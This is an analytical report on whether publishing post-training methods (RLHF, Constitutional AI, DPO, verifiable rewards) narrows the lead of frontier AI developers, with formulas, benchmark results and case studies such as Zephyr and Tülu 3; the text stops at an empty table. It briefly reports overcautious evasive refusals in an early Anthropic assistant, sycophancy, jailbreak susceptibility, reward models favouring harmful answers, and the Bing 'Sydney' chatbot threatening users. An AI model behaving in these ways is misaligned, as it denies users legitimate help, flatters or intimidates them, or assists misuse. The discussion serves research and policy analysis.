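# Published post-training methods and the lead of frontier AI developers

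## The argument and its terms

Post-training is the stage of a language model's training that comes after it has learned to predict text. It turns a system that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed some of its main methods, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), partly as safety research to make AI systems do what people intend. They published the methods, and other developers adopted them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as standard on current models, and as commercially valuable regardless of any concern about catastrophe, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people.

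This commercial value raises a worry about publication. In this report, the leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a follower is any developer behind it. Neither term implies anything about how careful a developer is. Lead time is the number of months before a follower matches a capability the leader already has. A cautious leader can use some of those months to test its newest model and make it safer without falling behind. If it publishes a method that makes models much more useful, followers may catch up sooner, leaving the leader less time for this work.

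The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general form of this argument before anyone had applied RLHF to a large language model. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) argued that openness about source code and science could tighten the competition around the arrival of advanced AI, so that a developer might be unable to win while using any safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. He judged openness about safety measures plausibly good. In the slides *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) tentatively put the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower at a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot, and zero in the limit. He still recommended openness for the time being, along with preparations for leading groups to stop sharing later, and he noted that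 a smaller gap could keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI.

RLHF fits both of Bostrom's categories. It is a safety measure, which he would share, and it is also a piece of science that improves products, which he thought might be dangerous to share. His general verdicts therefore do not settle the case, which needs an argument of its own. That argument has five premises:

1. Post-training methods developed for safety add much usefulness to a model at low cost.
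2. Publication brings that gain to followers sooner than they would otherwise have it.
3. Followers gain relative to the leader, so the lead narrows.
4. Cautious leaders need the lead for safety work.
5. The loss of lead outweighs the safety that followers gain from the same methods.

The conclusion that developers should hold such methods back, at least for a while, depends on all five premises. Premise 2 compares the actual world with one in which nobody published, so it depends on how soon others would have found the methods. Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF, and his critic Oliver Habryka disagree about this. Premise 3 needs similar care because followers also catch up by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), by hiring the leader's staff and by getting more or better chips. A lead that shrinks for those reasons is no evidence against publishing. Premise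 4 holds most clearly under either of two conditions that Bostrom listed: safety takes significant extra work after the AI is complete, or safe operation at first carries a large performance penalty. It also assumes that the leader is more careful than its followers. If a follower is more careful, a narrower lead could be an improvement.

The opposing view is that a published safety method raises the standard of every developer that adopts it. According to *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, publishing alignment methods gives up almost no lead time because they do not help anyone train bigger models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly argued for sharing the data used in such training, and warned that AI as a whole could become less safe if alignment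 became a competitive advantage that companies guarded.

### What post-training does to a base model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token; a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to make these predictions on web pages, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens in total. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it has been trained only to continue text in a likely way.

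Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows the difference with a single prompt, the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then names the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, replies with a complete sentence about Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models could supply the fact, but a list of office-holders is also a likely continuation of the prompt, and nothing in the base model's training favours an answer over a list.

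This is why many researchers think of post-training as drawing out abilities that a base model already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as a way to "unlock" capabilities that were hard to reach by careful prompting. Lambert similarly thinks that, with the earlier methods, the base model sets a ceiling and post-training helps the developer reach it. He leaves open whether the much larger reinforcement learning runs of recent years also teach new abilities. This matters for premise 3 because, to the extent that post-training only draws out existing abilities, a follower with a weak base model cannot use a published method to exceed that model's ceiling.

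### Four methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. It requires good responses to a set of prompts, written by people or generated by another model, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs.

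RLHF needs only people who can recognise one. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person says which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point advantage means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers earn high scores. The quantity it maximises is the average score minus a penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift from those of the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that pursues the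 score too hard will find answers that score well without being good.

AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judgements with a model's. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model first answers prompts designed to bring out harmful behaviour, then criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles. The rewritten answers are used for supervised fine-tuning. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but people still provide the labels for helpfulness. The method uses roughly ten written principles, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels.

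Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks that a program can grade, such as by checking the final answer in mathematics or running tests in coding. The method does not need a reward model, which removes one source of error, but the developer has to hope that what the model learns carries over to work that no program can grade. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 project named the method in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized it in 2025 with its reasoning model R1.

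### Which methods began as safety research

RLHF in its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games or simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks without access to the game's score or the robot's true reward. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The paper cites a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and its contribution was to reduce the human feedback required enough to make the approach practical for deep learning.

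The paper gives two reasons for the project on its first page. One is the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from what people value. The other is that many useful tasks have no clear reward function, so solving the problem "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". The commercial potential of RLHF was therefore visible from the start, and "safety research" describes only one of the project's motives.

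OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019. In January 2022 it announced that InstructGPT had become the default on its paid service, and called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. Ouyang and colleagues published the recipe, which is supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. They also reported that contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. In April 2022 Anthropic presented an assistant trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, and released its helpfulness data. In December it published Constitutional AI, whose first stated aim was to let AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

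Ouyang and colleagues also explain why a safety researcher would want such a method to be commercially attractive. They call the performance a model loses through alignment training the alignment tax, and note that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. A method with a low or negative tax spreads without any rule requiring it. But a low or negative tax also gives a follower a reason to copy the method even if it has no interest in safety. Premises 1 and 2 rely on this incentive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats RLHF as both an alignment strategy and an engineering tool.

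The other two methods have a weaker claim to be safety research. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary machine learning, and other groups had used it to teach models to follow instructions before InstructGPT. OpenAI cites two such projects, FLAN and T0. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards developed around mathematics and code, where the aim is better reasoning. Lambert reports that developers now put a growing share of their post-training effort into it, while work on human preferences moves more slowly. Premise 1 therefore applies only to RLHF and AI feedback, and safety research does not account for everything that post-training now adds.

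### A faster field and a narrower lead

A published method can speed up every developer, or it can help followers gain on the leader. Suppose two runners are on a long road, both moving at 10 kilometres an hour, with one 5 kilometres ahead. If better shoes raise both runners' speed to 12.5 kilometres an hour, each will finish earlier, but the gap will still be 5 kilometres. If only the runner behind has the shoes, the gap shrinks by 2.5 kilometres every hour and closes after two hours.

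A lead measured in months can shrink when the whole field moves faster, so a shorter lead does not by itself show that followers are gaining. Before the new shoes, the second runner passed each milestone 30 minutes after the first. With both in new shoes, the delay is 24 minutes, although neither has gained any distance on the other. A one-off push that carried both runners 2 kilometres forward would change neither the distance between them nor the delay.

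Faster progress can do harm even when the order of developers stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability for safety work. Much of the criticism of RLHF is about this kind of harm. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano, argues that a small advance early in a period of exponential progress can bring dangerous systems much closer. A commenter objected that such an advance brings them closer only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make it. This dispute would make sense even if there were only one developer, so it cannot establish premise 3.

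The two effects can be opposite. Bostrom noted that a general rule of openness might slow research, because companies that cannot profit from keeping their ideas secret have less reason to invest in new ones. Followers could catch up under such a rule while the whole field slowed.

The effect on the lead also depends on who publishes. When a university releases a method, leader and follower can both adopt it at once, and the lead grows or shrinks depending on which of them benefits more. A leader that publishes its own method already has the benefit of it. OpenAI's customers, for example, had been using InstructGPT models in a trial version for more than a year before the January 2022 announcement. Such a publication directly benefits followers, and the leader benefits only if outsiders improve the method or find faults in it.

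## How much usefulness and how much safety post-training adds

RLHF is the best test of premise 1 because OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed measurements in 2022 of how much more useful it made their models, and of its drawbacks.

### The RLHF objective

OpenAI collected its comparisons by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, much more data than a single choice between two answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

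Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer that the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the earlier formula for the probability that a person prefers the first answer, with d as the difference between the two scores. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

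The average score minus the penalty for drift, which reinforcement learning then maximises, is in full

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The average covers many prompts and the model's own answers to them. π(y|x) is the model's current probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving the same answer. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily to penalize drift from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.23 points.

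The exact solution to this problem is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, then with β = 0.5 the higher-scoring answer ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that RLHF makes some of the starting model's possible answers more common and others rarer.

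Neither formula has a term for helpfulness or safety. Both enter only through people's choices, and a developer who reversed every choice could use the same program to train a model to give the answers people disliked. In their April 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues measured how much a reward model depends on the instructions given to raters. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary writing tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one set of choices did much worse than chance on the other. One trained mainly on the helpfulness choices tended to favour the more harmful answer, because a full answer to a would-be robber looks more helpful than a polite refusal. Reward models trained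 on both sets learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and refusal in harmful ones.

A developer can therefore adopt the published procedure and leave out the harmlessness data. The resulting model is more useful but also easier to misuse. Bai and colleagues found that their purely helpful models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

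### What InstructGPT gained and what it cost

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred it to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

Part of this advantage disappears when a user knows how to prompt GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the better of their prompts, GPT-3 still lost 71% of comparisons with InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for another part. In 73% of comparisons, the full InstructGPT model beat a model of the same size trained only to imitate example answers, so the human-feedback stage also contributed.

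These numbers measure performance on the kinds of tasks customers were paying for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, which standard benchmarks mostly test, made up only about 18%. The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. But Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with ratings from contractors who had produced none of the training data.

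The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the difference disappeared without that request. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and they said that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it followed harmful instructions. InstructGPT was safer in that it did what its user asked more reliably. This also made it a better product, but it offered little protection against users with bad intentions.

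The cost was small. OpenAI counts computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 units and reinforcement learning took 60, while training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640:

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

OpenAI's final post-training used about 1.8% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. This figure excludes wages and experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues report that data collection and all the training runs, including experimental ones, still cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

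### The alignment tax in 2022

Plain RLHF also made InstructGPT score lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation. OpenAI's researchers reduced this alignment tax by also rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. They added a term to the objective equal to γ times the average log-probability that the model gives to such text, where γ is a weight set by the developer. This recovered most of the lost performance without making contractors like the answers less, though the model still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

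Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the alignment tax, the loss of capability from RLHF, depended on a model's size. They trained models of various sizes to be helpful and harmless and tested them on seven standard benchmarks. The small models suffered severe taxes. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base models when the prompt included no examples, and the same when it included some. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had first trained on code, presumably because they had become better at following instructions. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to deploy a large model without such training.

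This strongly supports premise 1, at least as of 2022. A developer with a large model could apply RLHF for a small share of the model's training cost, lose almost nothing on standard tests and gain a product that customers clearly preferred.

### What AI feedback changed

Bai and colleagues' first assistant was evasive, a fault that mattered for both safety and sales. It often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts, and the model learned to evade other prompts too.

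*Constitutional AI* was partly an attempt to fix this. For that paper, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked with the resulting models and chose between pairs of answers. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback alone. The new models were almost never evasive and usually explained why they objected to a request.

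The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human-feedback data came from people who were not given that instruction. Models trained too much on AI feedback also became preachy and added stock reassurances to most of their replies to harmful prompts.

The paper also gives the clearest evidence that RLHF does not inherently make models safer. Anthropic rated the harmfulness of its models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4 throughout training. The model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful, probably because it grew more willing to assist with dangerous tasks.

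AI feedback also makes it cheaper for a company to change how its model behaves. The company can rewrite a principle and generate new comparisons instead of paying people to label the data again. Any developer with a model good enough to judge responses can save money this way.

### A unit for usefulness

Preference rates are hard to compare with scores in mathematics or coding. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C and then improves its performance on a given task with a post-training method. If reaching the same performance through a larger training run alone would have taken computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the method improved performance on that task as much as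 five times the training computation would have.

Most of the methods in the survey, which also covered much besides RLHF, including prompting and tool use, had gains above 5. Many had gains above 20, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. InstructGPT's estimated gain at following instructions was more than 3,900. Supervised fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and human feedback then helped more than a further 130-fold increase would have, which gives 30 × 130 = 3,900. The gain was more than 130 on three public benchmarks that test truthfulness and summarisation, but there was no gain on many others.

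Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 3,900 overly optimistic because it rests on the preference ratings that RLHF trains a model to earn. Their unit also gives huge values wherever extra computation achieves little. That seems to be the case here, since on the same measure a well-chosen prompt did more for GPT-3 than a 130-fold increase in size. Larger base models know more, but they are not much better at following instructions. The estimate therefore means that OpenAI could hardly have achieved the same improvement by building a bigger base model, not that RLHF made GPT-3 thousands of times more capable.

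InstructGPT's post-training used a small fraction of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimate 0.31%, while OpenAI's figures imply 1.8%. The two agree on supervised fine-tuning, at about 0.14%, but differ roughly tenfold on reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues counted only the tokens that the model processed, which probably misses much of the extra computation in reinforcement learning.

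### Comparing usefulness with safety

People sometimes say that RLHF adds at least as much usefulness as safety. Testing this claim requires measuring the two separately, which many safety benchmarks do not allow. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and reduced them to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

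| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) | Three sets of attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
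| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two standard measures of alignment with human preferences, therefore correlate with capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem of correlating closely with capability. Ren and colleagues also argue that "alignment" in current practice amounts to business alignment, meaning that developers train models on customers' preferences about tasks such as summarising and completing code, and people prefer competent answers.

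These correlations do not show how much RLHF contributes to either quality. All 26 models had been through post-training, and they differed greatly in size and training data, so the study mainly describes what happens as base models improve. Ren and colleagues also found that some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, which suggests that a strong base model can matter more than post-training.

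Compute-equivalent gain doesn't work as a unit for safety either. It measures how much extra training computation would match a method's effect. Sycophancy got worse in models trained with more computation, so if a post-training method reduces it, there may be no amount of extra computation that would do the same. "As much usefulness as safety" has no definite meaning without another common scale, and nobody has proposed a convincing one. Premise 1 requires only that the gain in usefulness be large and cheap, so it doesn't need the comparison. For the decision about publishing, it is more helpful to ask which methods make a model better at its customers' tasks and which add safety that a bigger model would not have anyway.

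### Three kinds of method

General preference training rewards the answers that people or a judge model rate higher, across all kinds of requests. InstructGPT is the standard example. This training adds both usefulness and safety, and a developer cannot easily get one without the other, because following instructions, keeping to the facts and understanding what the user meant are part of both. Premise 1 fits this kind of method best.

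Training a model to refuse harmful requests uses the same methods with different data, and its benefit is mainly safety. The jailbreak correlations in *Safetywashing* suggest that refusals do not become more robust simply because models become more capable. Refusal training also has some commercial value, because businesses want a model they can put in front of the public, and a chatbot that threatens its users, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney" did in 2023, embarrasses its maker. But it does not make a model better at writing or programming, and when done badly it makes the model evasive. A trailing developer that copies a better refusal method does little to close its capability gap with the leader.

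Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly adds usefulness. The objective is nearly the same as for RLHF, except that r(x, y) is 1 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 if it does not, and some developers drop the penalty for drift. A correct proof or a working program is valuable to customers whether or not the model is safe. The method may also help safety, because these models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to monitor. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined whether the training makes that reasoning trustworthy. One test checked whether a second model could tell from the written reasoning which answer it led to. The paper also examined whether the final answer depended on the reasoning, and concluded that rewarding correct answers is not enough to secure either property.

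Developers learned from RLHF how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and training with verifiable rewards builds on that experience. Someone who defends premise 1 could therefore credit safety research with part of the later gains. The credit should be modest, because the underlying algorithms came from general machine learning and the idea of checking answers automatically did not come from alignment research.

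### Which kind drives progress

Since 2024, most of the evidence about large gains from post-training has concerned reasoning models, which developers train largely with verifiable rewards. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an August 2025 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, compared such models with their likely predecessors. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well on a test of PhD-level science questions as its predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the training computation. Across several models and three science and mathematics tests, the central estimate was a gain equivalent to about 10 times the training computation, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The additional training probably used less than 20% as much computation as the original training.

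About half of that gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers, which costs money every time someone uses it. Extended thinking made the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10 to 20 times as long. The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and little in creative writing, where a program cannot easily judge the result and human preferences still have to provide the reward.

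In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capabilities index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since the acceleration began five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. The data end in December 2025. Developers' use of computation also suggests that post-training adds to capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

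According to Lambert, developers had moved on by 2026 to training agents that act over many steps. As an example of how much computing reinforcement learning now requires, he cited the training run for Olmo 3.1, an openly documented reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The run used 224 processors for about 28 days, and performance was still improving when the team had to stop.

Premise 1 is therefore weaker for current methods than it was for those of 2022. General preference training still turns a base model into a product, but every serious developer already does it, so a new paper on it offers a refinement and changes much less than InstructGPT did. The methods that have recently added the most capability are the least connected to safety research, and a policy of withholding safety methods would not cover them.

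### Does post-training only draw out what is already there?

One objection to premise 1 is that post-training only draws out what a base model can already do, and so adds no capability. The best evidence for this objection comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better on mathematical benchmarks when given one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. Training had made correct solutions more likely but had also narrowed the range of solutions that the models tried.

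*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this might happen. The model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no success to reinforce, but it would have to learn from those problems to learn something new. The paper argues that developers can overcome this limit with a curriculum, which means controlling the choice or order of training problems.

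Others dispute the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that stricter test, the trained models outperformed their base models at every number of attempts.

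Premise 1 can hold whichever side is right, because it concerns usefulness to customers. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 200 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so in one sense it already has the ability. But a customer who asks once will nearly always get a wrong answer. If post-training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, it has taught the model nothing new by the standard of pass@200, but it has turned an almost useless tool into a fairly good one.

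The objection is stronger where a program can check whether an answer is correct. A developer could skip the training, run the base model 200 times and keep an answer that passes, though it would pay for 200 attempts each time. No such program exists for the writing and brainstorming that made up most of InstructGPT's tasks, so someone would have to read all 200 drafts.

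## How published methods reach followers

Premise 2 requires that followers can use what leaders publish. A paper on RLHF gives them the objective and the order of the steps, but they still need a strong base model, thousands of human comparisons, processors to train on, and engineers who know what to change when a training run fails. How much a paper helps therefore depends on what is released with it and what the follower already has.

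| Release | What a follower gets | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The objective, the order of the stages and often the main settings | Code, data, a base model and computing power |
| Dataset | Prompts with good answers, or pairs of answers with a judgement | Code, a base model, computing power, and data for any skill the dataset leaves out |
| Training code | A working implementation | Data, a base model and computing power |
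| Weights of a base model | The most expensive ingredient | Code, data and computing power for post-training |
| Weights of a post-trained model | A finished product | Hardware to run it, and everything else if it wants to build its own |

### Anthropic's preference data

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which accompanied its 2022 work on RLHF, contains about 170,000 conversations. Each ends with two answers from a language model and a label showing which one a crowdworker preferred. At the time, few groups outside the large companies could have made such a dataset, because this required a capable chat model to write the answers and paid workers to compare them.

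*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models and that over 1,000 papers had cited it. The model count comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The count includes small experimental models and misses any whose makers did not name their training data. It therefore shows that the data spread widely, but not that it helped any serious competitor of Anthropic. Chehbouni and colleagues also doubt that training on the data makes models much safer.

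The dataset probably mattered more as a test bed. Researchers could use it to test improvements to RLHF on real human preferences without collecting their own, and one result was a much simpler method.

### Constitutional AI at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, one of the strongest Chinese developers, used Constitutional AI to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, two years after Anthropic published the method. In mathematics and programming, DeepSeek could often check answers automatically. For more open questions, it had V3 itself judge the answers, combined several judgements by voting, and used the result as feedback for further training. DeepSeek reported that this significantly improved V3 in subjective evaluations, where a judge rates the quality of an answer. It also said it could steer the model by adding principles.

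DeepSeek's use of AI feedback is a clear case of a follower putting a leader's safety research to commercial use. Anthropic had used AI feedback to make its models less harmful, while DeepSeek emphasised better answers in general. The procedure DeepSeek described needed no data from Anthropic and no access to its models. But DeepSeek gave no figure for the improvement and did not compare V3 with a version trained without the method, so outsiders cannot tell how much the method helped.

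### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because the language model has to write new answers throughout the reinforcement learning, which adds computation, and because the training often becomes unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

They began with the exact solution to the RLHF problem, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the score gives

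r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

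As before, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the other one. At the start of training π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the other a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49. The developer needs a file of comparisons, the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model. The training otherwise works like supervised fine-tuning.

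Rafailov and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarised forum posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by conventional RLHF. In a conversation test using Anthropic's dataset, DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried whose answers beat those Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred.

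A follower in 2023 could therefore choose a cheaper method than the one the leaders had published. A university had developed this cheaper method with the help of a leader's data. Companies deciding whether to publish will find such indirect benefits hard to foresee.

### Zephyr

DPO was used to train a popular open model within five months of its publication. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Hugging Face applied it to Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral. The team first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. It then applied DPO to a public collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models. GPT-4 had rated the answers, so the team paid no human raters. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors (32 to 64 processor-hours).

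Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large and expensive set of human judgements. GPT-4 scored 8.99. Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. Its MT-Bench score is probably a little too high, because GPT-4 grades the answers and tends to favour models trained on its outputs.

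Tunstall and colleagues also tested the stages separately. The model scored 6.64 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 7.00 when one pass of DPO followed. With DPO alone it scored only 4.76, partly because it never properly learned the format of a conversation. The published method improved the model noticeably, but much of Zephyr's quality came from Mistral's base model and from text that OpenAI's models had written. The team said it had not tried to make the model safe.

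### Tülu 3

With *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, set out to match a large company's whole post-training process and publish all of it. The institute released the training data, the code, the settings, the model after each stage and an account of what had failed. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts, followed by DPO on roughly 350,000 comparisons and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

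Tülu 3 and Meta's own chat models started from the same Llama 3.1 base models, so they differ only in post-training. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 74.1 for Meta's version. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised Tülu 3's average from 72.6 to 76.2. Reinforcement learning then left the average unchanged, though it slightly improved results in mathematics. The institute had used these same benchmarks to choose its data and settings, which probably gives Tülu 3 some advantage. Even so, an outside group with a published recipe did about as well as the company that had built the base model.

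The recipe moved easily to other models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the institute applied the best practices of Tülu 3 to OLMo 2, a model family whose base models it had also trained. DPO has since become a regular part of open recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base and post-trained models, lists DPO among the training stages of OLMo 2, its successor Olmo 3, and Apertus, an open Swiss model.

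### What a follower still has to supply

Lambert and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on the base model. They fine-tuned four base models on the same supervised data and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems, the grade-school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Model before post-training | Parameters | Score on MATH | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
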